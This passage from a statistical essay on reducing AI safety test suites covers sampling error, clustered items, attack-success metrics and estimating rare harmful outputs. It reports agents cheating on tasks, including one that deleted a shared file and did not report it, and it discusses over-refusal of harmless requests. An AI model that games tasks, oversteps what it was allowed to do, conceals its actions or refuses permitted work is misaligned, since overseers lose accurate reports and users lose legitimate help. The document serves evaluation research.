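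The weights also affect how well a small test can reproduce the ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models by a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and 25 adaptive items reproduced that ranking with a correlation of only 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing raised a model's score on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. With all eight benchmarks and 25 random items, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. No selection method they tested improved the correlation as much on the unreversed average.

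They conclude that evaluators should make sure a combined score is coherent before shortening the tests behind it. But the reversed score measures strictness, because it gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get the top mark on all three benchmarks. Someone choosing an assistant may well want the plain average, which rewards models that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That ranking is harder to reproduce with few items because the differences in strictness, which dominate the individual benchmarks, largely cancel out in the average.

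A better solution is to test each ability separately. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over one pooled test of all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. With separate short tests, an evaluator can report a score for each ability and let users weight the scores themselves, and changing the weights requires no new answers. A refusal test would need separate scores for harmful and harmless requests, because a single strictness score can't distinguish a model that handles both well from one that is mediocre at both.

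## When test items are not independent samples

The selection methods so far all try to reproduce a model's score on the full suite. But people who read a safety score usually want to know how often the model will misbehave on requests outside the suite. These two estimates need different assumptions, and a reduced suite can be accurate for one while revealing little about the other.

### The score on this suite

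For the first target, we can treat the suite as a complete population of $N$ items, and a model's results on them as fixed numbers that we would learn by running everything. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, borrow this view from survey statistics. Chance enters only when the evaluator draws the items. If every set of $k$ items is equally likely, every item has the same chance of selection, so the sample average is correct on average. Its variance is

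$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)\frac{S^2}{k},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the results across the suite. The formula has no term for correlation between items. Near-copies may all pass or fail together, but a random draw includes them in proportion to their number.

The factor in brackets shrinks the error when the sample covers much of the suite. According to *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026), a random sample of 5,000 MMLU questions, 36% of the test, estimates any model's score to within 1.54 points with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much of the test the sample covers, gives a margin of 1.92 points.

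Suppose a suite has 5,000 items, 100 from each of 50 templates. A model fails every item from ten of the templates and passes all the others, so it scores 80%. A random sample of 500 items estimates this score with a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as if the failures were scattered across templates. A sample of five whole templates drawn at random also has 500 items, but its standard error is 17 points.

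How the evaluator selects items therefore matters for this target, not how strongly their results are correlated. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the same argument for economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They simulated ten million units in 100 clusters, set a treatment's effect to +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, and drew 1% of the units at random. The usual correction for clusters raised the standard error of the average effect from 0.004 to 0.100, but repeating the draw 10,000 times showed that 0.004 was right.

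### The world the suite stands for

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats the questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. On this view, the 50 templates are also a sample. The score of 80% on the full 5,000 items then has a standard error of about 5.7 points as an estimate for all the templates the suite could have included. For the random 500 items, the standard error is 6.0 points. Dropping 90% of the suite adds little uncertainty about the larger population, but only because the uncertainty was already large with the full suite.

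IRT and other fitted models don't rely on a random draw. They predict the results on items that nobody ran from a theory of how items are related, so even their estimate of the fixed suite's score depends on that theory. This table shows which assumptions each kind of estimate needs:

| Assumption | Random subset, for the score on this suite | Any suite, for the wider world | Fitted models such as IRT |
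|---|---|---|---|
| Items come at random from the population of interest | No | Yes | Only for the wider world |
| Outcomes are independent once we know the model | No | Yes, for ordinary standard errors | Yes |
| The suite is one population, not a mixture with arbitrary weights | No | Yes | Yes, with a single ability scale |
| The score is an average over items | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Items from the population of interest

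People who build safety suites write or collect the prompts and rarely sample them at random. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model might misbehave only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the suite but common among users. A perfect score therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless we assume some link between the suite's prompts and users' requests.

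Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the queries. But the queries come from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to compare them with.

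Some test items fall outside the population they were meant to represent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be harmless for two. A model that answers the two harmless prompts gets a worse safety score for doing so.

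A larger sample doesn't correct a biased selection. Kawano and colleagues tested this on conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if every response had been equally likely to be drawn. The bias stayed the same as the sample grew, while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A test suite has a similar bias if its prompts were chosen because they once made a model fail.

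### Fifty templates and 163 independent items

Items from one template tend to pass or fail together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two items from the same template, and suppose that items from different templates are independent. With $m$ items per template and $n$ items in total, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. The term in brackets is the design effect. Each item brings its own variance, plus a share $\rho$ of that variance for each of the $m-1$ others in its group. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally precise.

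For 5,000 items from 50 templates with $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$, and the effective sample size is about 163. Keeping all 50 templates but fewer items from each gives:

| Items per template | Items in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 163 |

Even with an unlimited number of items per template, the effective size would never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167. A one-percent suite therefore loses less precision than its size suggests when it is used to estimate behaviour beyond the suite. With one item from each template, its standard error is only 1.8 times that of the full suite, whereas cutting 5,000 independent items to 50 would multiply the error by ten. This depends on spreading the items across templates, because fifty items from a single template would be worth only about three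 independent ones.

Clusters also affect how sure we can be of the order of models. In the earlier example, model A was 2 points better than model B, and they disagreed on 6% of items. On 5,000 independent items, A's lead would be 5.8 standard errors. If the differences between their results had a correlation of 0.3 within templates, the lead would be only about one standard error. Even if a reduced suite reproduced the full ranking perfectly, we still wouldn't know which model is safer on new templates. The relevant correlation is between the differences, as in Miller's formula for comparing two models, so a template's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both.

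Passing every item is also weaker evidence of safety when the items are not independent. A model that fails 1% of items has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent ones. If the 500 items come from 50 templates, and items from the same template always pass or fail together, the chance rises to 61%.

### How strong the correlation is

Miller measured the effect on three capability benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio in the column before it.

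| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a much wider range of correlations. In GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem, the correlation within templates was 0.74 for the one model tested. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within projects was only about 0.04.

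None of these figures comes from a safety suite, but researchers could calculate one for a safety suite from existing response matrices. AIR-Bench's 5,694 items form groups of three if each base prompt is grouped with its two rewordings. They would provide as much information as about 3,560 independent items if the correlation within groups were 0.3, and about 2,300 if it were 0.74. Larger groups, such as prompts about the same regulation, could reduce these numbers further.

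In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested for correlation between prompts without using group labels. They shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between prompts. On all four benchmarks, the real results showed significantly more structure than the shuffled ones. This doesn't prove that prompts remain correlated once we know the model. Shuffling also makes all prompts about equally hard, so a benchmark with independent results but a mix of easy and hard prompts would also differ from its shuffled version.

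Their evidence on causes is more useful. The ANLI benchmark includes people's explanations of why a model got a question wrong. Questions with similar explanations tended to get similar results across models, but questions with similar wording did not. This suggests grouping safety prompts by the weakness they exploit as well as by their text.

Correlated items also make IRT estimates look more precise than they are, because IRT adds up the items' information as if the answers were independent. If an item gives one unit of information, ten copies of it count as ten units, and the software reports a standard error of 0.32 for the model's ability. If the copies always get the same answer, the correct standard error is 1. An adaptive test might even select such copies more often, because they all have the same high discrimination.

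### Agents that share a task

Tests of agents produce clusters of related scores in several ways. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, scores each run on many criteria. The criteria within a task share one request and one environment, so the paper's statistical analysis resamples whole tasks. *WorkWorlds* has only eight tasks and warns that its 95% intervals may not have 95% coverage.

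Repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.81 between their outcomes. At those correlations, 100 runs of each of 20 tasks would be only as informative as 25 to 78 independent runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends averaging the runs within each task before calculating the error across tasks. More runs make each task's average more precise but don't add tasks. Miller gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

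Runs on different tasks can be correlated too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) names shared infrastructure among runs launched together as a likely cause. For instance, if a tool the agents need goes down, every run in the batch may fail. An evaluator can reduce this problem by spreading each task's runs over several batches.

Repeatedly splitting the same data doesn't remove the dependence. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) divides a fixed pool of task families in many ways, and notes that the variation between splits doesn't measure uncertainty about new families. The same caution applies to the item-selection studies, where Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly split one pool of models. Averaging over splits makes the result depend less on one lucky split, but it doesn't add models to the pool.

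### Weights that nobody chose

A combined score is a mixture of the scores on its parts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_g w_g s_g,$$

where $s_g$ is the score on group $g$ and $w_g$ is the group's share of the total weight. In most suites, the weights depend on how many items or benchmarks each group happens to have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose eight benchmarks measured at least two largely separate abilities, warn that a plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks measure.

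Adding benchmarks that provide no new information can change how models rank. With one benchmark of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, the lenient model from the earlier example averages 85% and the strict one 67.5%. If we add three more benchmarks of harmful requests, and each model scores the same on them as it did on the first, the strict model averages 84% and the lenient one 82%.

Ailem and colleagues studied how much weights matter by giving every prompt a random weight, 100,000 times. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%, and on ANLI the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. Score changes this large are expected, because random weights on 1,200 separate prompts act much like drawing a new sample of prompts. For a model that scores about 50%, the typical change is only 1.4 points, but the highest and lowest of 100,000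 scores should be around 12 points apart. The top two models on ANLI must have been almost tied to swap places so often.

Weights that favour whole groups are a more serious problem, because their effects don't average out. When Ailem and colleagues grouped prompts by models' results and reweighted them by group, some models moved as many as five places in the ranking. Qiu found a similar effect in SWE-bench when choosing projects at random, with equal chances for large and small ones. Scores were 3 to 4 points below the average over all tasks, because the small projects had too much influence.

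A random subset gives each group of items the same weight as the full suite does, even if those weights make little sense. Evaluators who want different weights have to sample each group separately and then combine the group scores using those weights.

### When one success is enough

Random sampling still relies on the score being an average over items, but many safety tests don't calculate it that way. They try several attacks (ways of getting past the model's safety training) on each harmful behaviour and count the behaviour as a failure if any attack works. This makes sense when an attacker can keep trying.

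A test suite might have 100 behaviours with ten attacks each. Model A fails one attack on every behaviour. Model B fails all ten attacks on 20 of the behaviours and none on the rest.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | Behaviours with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 20% |

A looks safer by the average, and B is far safer by the actual rule. A reduced suite can't fix this by estimating the average more precisely. If an evaluator keeps a random few of the ten attacks for every behaviour and applies the rule to those, the expected failure rates are:

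| Attacks kept per behaviour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% |

With one attack per behaviour, the reduced suite reverses the models' ranking. With two, it can't separate them, and with three or more it tends to rank them correctly. Its estimate of A's failure rate stays too low until it includes all ten attacks.

Repeated attempts with the same prompt have a similar effect. If each attempt independently produces an unsafe answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a probability of 1% becomes 98% after 392 attempts. In their experiment, they sampled 49 answers per prompt at various randomness settings. The average rate of unsafe answers stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of prompts with at least one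 unsafe answer rose with randomness. They conclude that comparing a rate based on one attempt with a rate based on many is meaningless, even if both are called "attack success rate".

Published results don't always make clear whether a harm rate is a share of prompts or of responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to a harmful response, with five responses sampled for each prompt. The share of responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five were harmful for each of those four prompts.

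A model's average attack success rate can be much lower than its rate when any success counts, even if both scores rank models in the same order. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested three models on 100 HarmBench behaviours and found average rates of 3%, 7% and 16%, against 43%, 85% and 100% when any success counted.

Corrections for clustering can fail for some scores. Qiu widened confidence intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which worked well for average scores. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and the problems came from ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. The theorems about condensed sets don't apply to this kind of score either, since they bound average losses.

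### Why linked nodes do not help

Graph condensation may not suit dependent test items, even though it works on data whose nodes are linked. An edge in a training graph only carries features from one node to another, and the training loss still adds up the errors of individual nodes.

To know how much a test's average score can vary, we need to know how much more likely a model is to fail one item if it fails another. The covariance between two items' scores measures this, and the variance of the average score is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of items, divided by $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of items. No condensation objective described so far includes these covariances. Luo and Xu show that gradient, distribution and trajectory matching all reduce the difference between average training updates on the real and synthetic data, but two suites can have the same averages and very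 different covariances. Jin and colleagues' condensed Reddit graph didn't even preserve the original pattern of edges.

A researcher could build a graph from the response matrix whose edges represent correlated outcomes. The estimated correlations would be the useful part, since an evaluator could apply them directly to decide how many items to take from each group. Condensing the graph into synthetic nodes would discard the template labels needed for that decision.

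### Drawing groups and keeping the weights

An evaluator who wants results that apply beyond the test suite should first decide what counts as a group, such as a template, an environment or a harmful behaviour, and then draw groups at random. The evaluator needs to keep all the items in a group when the scoring rule combines them, and may find it convenient to do so when setting up an environment takes most of the work. Otherwise, it is better to take a few items from many groups. Qiu calculates that when problems from the same template have a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the estimate by only about 2%.

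The error estimate has to use the groups too, and the reduced suite may contain too few of them. Resampling whole projects gave intervals that covered the true SWE-bench score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other systems' earlier results and widened the intervals to account for it, and these covered the true score 94% to 95% of the time. Results from as few as three earlier systems worked nearly as well as those from ten. The response matrix of a safety suite could be used to estimate the correlation in the same way, although the correlation varies between models.

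Items can have unequal chances of selection as long as the evaluator records them. If item $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of selection and result $y_i$, the estimate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

is correct on average for the full suite. Suppose an evaluator keeps all 20 items about one grave risk and draws 30 of the other 4,980. Each of the 20 has a weight of 1, and each of the 30 has a weight of 166. If a model fails ten of the first group and three of the second, it has an estimated $10 + 3 \times 166 = 508$ failures, or 10.2% of the suite. The unweighted failure rate on the 50 items is 26%.

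*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) applies this idea to a graph of financial transactions. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples the legitimate ones at known rates, so the share of illicit transactions that a model catches has no sampling error. A safety evaluator can keep every item about a grave risk, but can't know in advance which items a new model will fail. Weights also can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, such as those left out by a rule that always takes the most informative items.

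Past models' answers can still make a random sample more precise. Kawano and colleagues describe an estimator that predicts the new model's result on every item, averages the predictions, and corrects the average using the sampled items. Suppose the predictions average 90% over the full suite and 88% on a simple random sample, but the model scores only 80% on that sample. The predictions are 8 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines such predictions with a sampling rule that adapts to the answers so far. On two benchmark suites, this method needed as few as a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling to produce equally narrow confidence intervals. The intervals' coverage is guaranteed only for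 large samples.

When one successful attack is enough to fail a behaviour, evaluators should sample behaviours instead of individual attacks, so that the score is again an average, now over behaviours. In the example with 100 behaviours, an evaluator could draw ten at random and run all ten attacks on each. That takes 100 runs, as many as trying one attack on every behaviour. Model A fails all ten behaviours, and B fails two on average. The standard error of B's failure rate is 12 percentage points, so the estimate is rough, but the models are almost certain to be ranked correctly. The evaluator can also stop testing a behaviour after the first success, because further attacks can't change the result. If the attacks are run in random order, this takes an average of 5.5 runs per behaviour for A and 8.2 for B.

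## Finding rare failures with a reduced suite

Recording each item's chance of selection keeps the average score correct in the long run, but it doesn't reveal failures on items outside the sample. For some decisions, a missed failure matters more than the average. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards accompany it. One severe failure could change either decision, even if the model passes almost every other test.

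A failure can be rare in three ways, and a small suite can miss each for a different reason. A model may fail only a few items but fail them every time, or it may fail an item in only one run out of thousands. It may also fail in a way that no earlier model has, in which case the response matrix has no record of the problem.

### Drawing 50 items from 5,000

Suppose a model always fails $m$ of the $N$ items in a suite and always passes the rest. If an evaluator keeps $k$ items at random, the chance of keeping at least one failing item is

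$$1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections that avoid every failing item. For a one-percent suite, 50 items out of 5,000, the formula gives:

| Failing items in the full suite | Chance that 50 random items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4,750 |
| 10 | 10% | about 1,290 |
| 100 | 64% | about 150 |

A suite cut to 1% of its items will probably reveal a weakness that affects 2% of the original items, but it will almost certainly miss one that affects a single item. To catch a single failing item reliably, the evaluator has to run nearly the whole suite.

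A clean result on the small suite also proves less than a clean result on the full one. If a model fails independent trials with probability $p$, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model has no failures in testing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 5.8% after 50 trials and 0.06% after 5,000. For a model that gets a million similar requests a day, these limits correspond to 58,000 and 600 failures a day. Both limits are too low if the test items are correlated.

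As a statement about the suite itself, a perfect score on 50 random items is compatible with about 290 failures among the 5,000.

### Agents that cheat in one run out of a hundred

Current models fail at rates low enough that 50 trials often show no failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary instead of doing the job properly. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared build cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%.

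A model that cheats 0.8% of the time has a $0.992^{50}$, or 67%, chance of showing no cheating in 50 independent runs. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 12%. The 4.1% rate is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and across that interval the chance of seeing no cheating in 50 runs falls from 55% to 2%.

The same 50 runs per model would do better at ranking, putting the two models in the right order 77% of the time, tying them 17% and reversing them 6%. In most of those correct rankings, GPT-6.2 Astra would not cheat in any run, so a buyer would learn which model cheats less but could wrongly conclude that Astra never cheats.

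These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they are not. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the published rate is the average over scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. With a budget of 50 runs, running every scenario twice would then miss the cheating 64% of the time. Running five randomly chosen scenarios ten times each would miss it 82% of the time, mostly because the sample would usually leave out the scenario where the model cheats.

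### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Even a full suite can miss a failure if it takes only one answer per item. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to bypass the models' safety training. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most probable next word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at an ordinary randomness setting. A judge model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

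| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same rate of harmful single answers, but the share of requests that ever produce a harmful answer differs by ten points between them. Phi-4's single-answer rate is nearly as high, yet far fewer requests ever lead it to give a harmful answer.

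The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, because only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer, but the rate may differ from model to model. Somebody would have to read the flagged answers to find out how many were flagged by mistake.

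Running a smaller suite repeatedly can make up for the missing items when failures are spread evenly across items, but it usually misses failures concentrated in a few. Suppose the budget is 5,000 answers, enough for either one pass over 5,000 items or 100 runs of the same 50 randomly chosen items. If every item fails in one run out of 5,000 on average, both plans have a 63% chance of showing a failure. But if ten items fail in 10% of runs and the rest never fail, the single pass has a 65% chance of showing a failure and the repeated runs only 10%. Both plans still produce one failure on average, but the repeated runs usually produce none, because the 50 items usually include none of the ten that fail, and occasionally produce ten or more.

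### Items that every past model passes

Random selection gives every item a chance of being kept, but a method that selects items to rank models can reduce that chance to zero. An item that every calibration model passes can't affect their ranking, so the method may drop it.

Both IRT studies of safety suites remove items on which all models agree before selecting any items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop every item without variation. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose results have almost no variance, but with at most 82 models this removes only items with the same result for every model, because a single failure among 82 lifts the variance above the cut-off.

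Removing items that every calibration model passed is sensible for ranking those models but harmful for finding new failures. Suppose the calibration models all passed 1,000 of 5,000 items, and a new model fails ten of those 1,000. A random sample of 50 items would include at least one of the ten about 10% of the time. A selection made after removing the 1,000 would never include one, even if it kept all 4,000 remaining items. Software developers keep tests that every past version of a program has passed so they can tell when a new version breaks something, and the same reasoning applies to a prompt that every past model has refused.

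Even if every model tested so far has passed an item, that isn't strong evidence that the next model will pass it. If 82 models pass an item and the next model is like a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing is 3.6%. Across 1,000 such items, even a much smaller chance of failing each one would add up to several failures on average.

Removing items with no variance also hides any item that every calibration model fails. Evaluators would presumably want to know about a harmful request that no existing model refuses.

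Items that models almost always pass remain after filtering, but selectors rarely choose them. Under IRT, an item that a model passes with 99% probability provides about 1/25 of the information of an evenly split item with the same discrimination, and at 99.9% it provides 1/250. A selector that maximises information would therefore choose such an item only after it had run out of more informative ones, however dangerous the request.

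Methods that group items by their results have a different weakness. If they did not remove the 1,000 items first, they would put them all in one group and choose one item to represent the group, with 20% of the total weight. A new model would then lose 20 points for failing that item but nothing for failing any of the other 999.

### Unusual wording and unusual behaviour

An evaluator could instead select for diversity, which keeps the odd prompts that random sampling usually misses. The proximity-graph method, for example, keeps prompts whose wording has no close match. But this selection can still miss rare failures, because a model can fail unexpectedly on an ordinary prompt.

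Consider an invented suite with 25 isolated prompts and 25 clusters of 199 near-copies, which makes 5,000 in total. A graph method keeps all the isolated prompts and one from each cluster. If it picks at random within a cluster, it compares with a purely random selection as follows:

| What the model fails | Random 50 | Diverse 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated prompt | 1% | 100% |
| One prompt in a cluster | 1% | 0.5% |
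| Ten prompts in one cluster | 10% | 5% |
| Every prompt in one cluster | 87% | 100% |

Diverse selection is better at finding failures on isolated prompts and failures that affect a whole cluster. It is worse when a model fails only some of the prompts in a cluster, because the reduced suite can include only one of several close variants, no matter how many are dangerous.

If the failing prompt is equally likely to be any of the 5,000, every way of choosing 50 has the same 1% chance of including it. Selecting for diversity makes unusual prompts more likely to be included and the others less likely, so it helps to find single failures only if models are more likely to fail on unusual prompts.

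The evidence gives little reason to expect similar prompts to fail together. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that models can respond differently to two similar capability questions, and Zhou and colleagues found the same for harmful requests. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, not intended as an attack, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Scattered failures within a cluster therefore seem common, and diverse selection finds these less often than random selection does.

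A model can also fail on a whole cluster, for instance if it has no defence against one style of attack. An evaluator who has labelled the attack styles can guard against missing such a failure by taking a few items from each style, without relying on embeddings.

### Groups too small for an average

Distribution matching can be even worse for rare groups than random sampling because it preserves only average features. Suppose 20 of 5,000 prompts (0.4%) form a distinct group, and the selector keeps 50 prompts with equal weights, so each counts for 2%. Leaving out the group makes its share wrong by 0.4 percentage points, while keeting one of its prompts makes the share wrong by 1.6 points. If the group's prompts all have identical features, and the remaining prompts all have identical features unrelated to the group's, the error in the average features is four times smaller without the group,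 so matching favors leaving it out.

An exact optimiser would therefore always drop those 20 prompts, while a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 18% of the time. In this simple case, the optimiser drops any group with fewer than 50 prompts, because the group's share of the full suite is less than half the weight of one kept item. Unequal weights solve the problem in principle, since one prompt with a weight of 0.4% would represent the group exactly, but the optimiser then has to choose the weights as well as the items.

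Synthetic training data have a similar problem. When a method matches the average gradient of a class, nodes that make up 1% of the class contribute 1% of the average unless their gradients are unusually large. But trajectory matching almost fully preserved the signal of anomalous nodes in the Yelp graph that Gong and colleagues tested.

However, that favourable result has limited relevance to rare failures. The condensed data could preserve what distinguished the anomalous nodes in Yelp because those nodes had labels, but nobody can label the items that a future model will fail.

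### Estimating rates below one in a thousand

For failures that occur in very few runs of a known item, researchers have found ways to need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the unsafe version does. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from $k$ samples is

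$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is $(100/500) \times (1/2000)$, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would contain no harmful one 95% of the time.

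Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to that activity while the model writes. If the unsafe version differed too much from the original, a few answers with large corrections would dominate the estimate, so they mix the two models' word probabilities and switch to the original model after the first part of the answer. They tune the strength of the change, the mixture and the switching point on 10% of the requests. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

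Evaluators can estimate how often a model fails by sampling from a version of it that has been pushed towards unsafe answers, but two requirements limit this method's use with reduced suites. Evaluators need access to the model's internal activity and the probabilities it assigns to words, which companies rarely give to outsiders. They must also know what sort of failure to push the model towards. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

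Other methods split the rare event into stages, which avoids the need to build an unsafe model. If one partial answer in ten reaches a first stage, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those ends in failure, the failure has a probability of one in 1,000. A few hundred samples per stage are enough to estimate it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from statistical physics. Text can't change by tiny steps, so this method searches the model's internal activations instead.

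All of this concerns items that the evaluator has kept. To estimate the risk from requests that nobody has tested, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest tested ones. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

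$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Here is an invented case in which the factor is two thirds:

| Riskiest request among | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% ($10^{-3}$) |
| 1,000 | 1% ($10^{-2}$) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% ($10^{-1.33}$) |
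| 100,000 | 13% ($10^{-0.89}$) |

An evaluator who had measured only the first two rows could forecast the other two.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to the transformed probabilities did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

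Forecasting assumes that the tested and untested requests come from the same distribution. A random subset of a suite meets this assumption for the rest of the suite, but a subset selected for ranking does not. Fifty items would also be fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the ten highest probabilities would be the top fifth of the sample, which is too large a share to represent the extreme. Forecasting therefore works best with a random subset of at least several hundred items and an efficient way to measure each item's probability. It can indicate that some untested request is probably dangerous, but it can't identify the request.

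### Forty high-risk items and ten others

An evaluator who cares most about certain failures can spend most of the budget on the items that would reveal them. Suppose experts mark 100 of the 5,000 items as high-risk. Instead of 50 random items, the evaluator draws 40 from these 100 and 10 from the other 4,900. If a model fails ten items in all, the chance of keeping at least one is:

| Failing items in the high-risk group | 40 high-risk and 10 others | 50 random items |
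|---|---|---|
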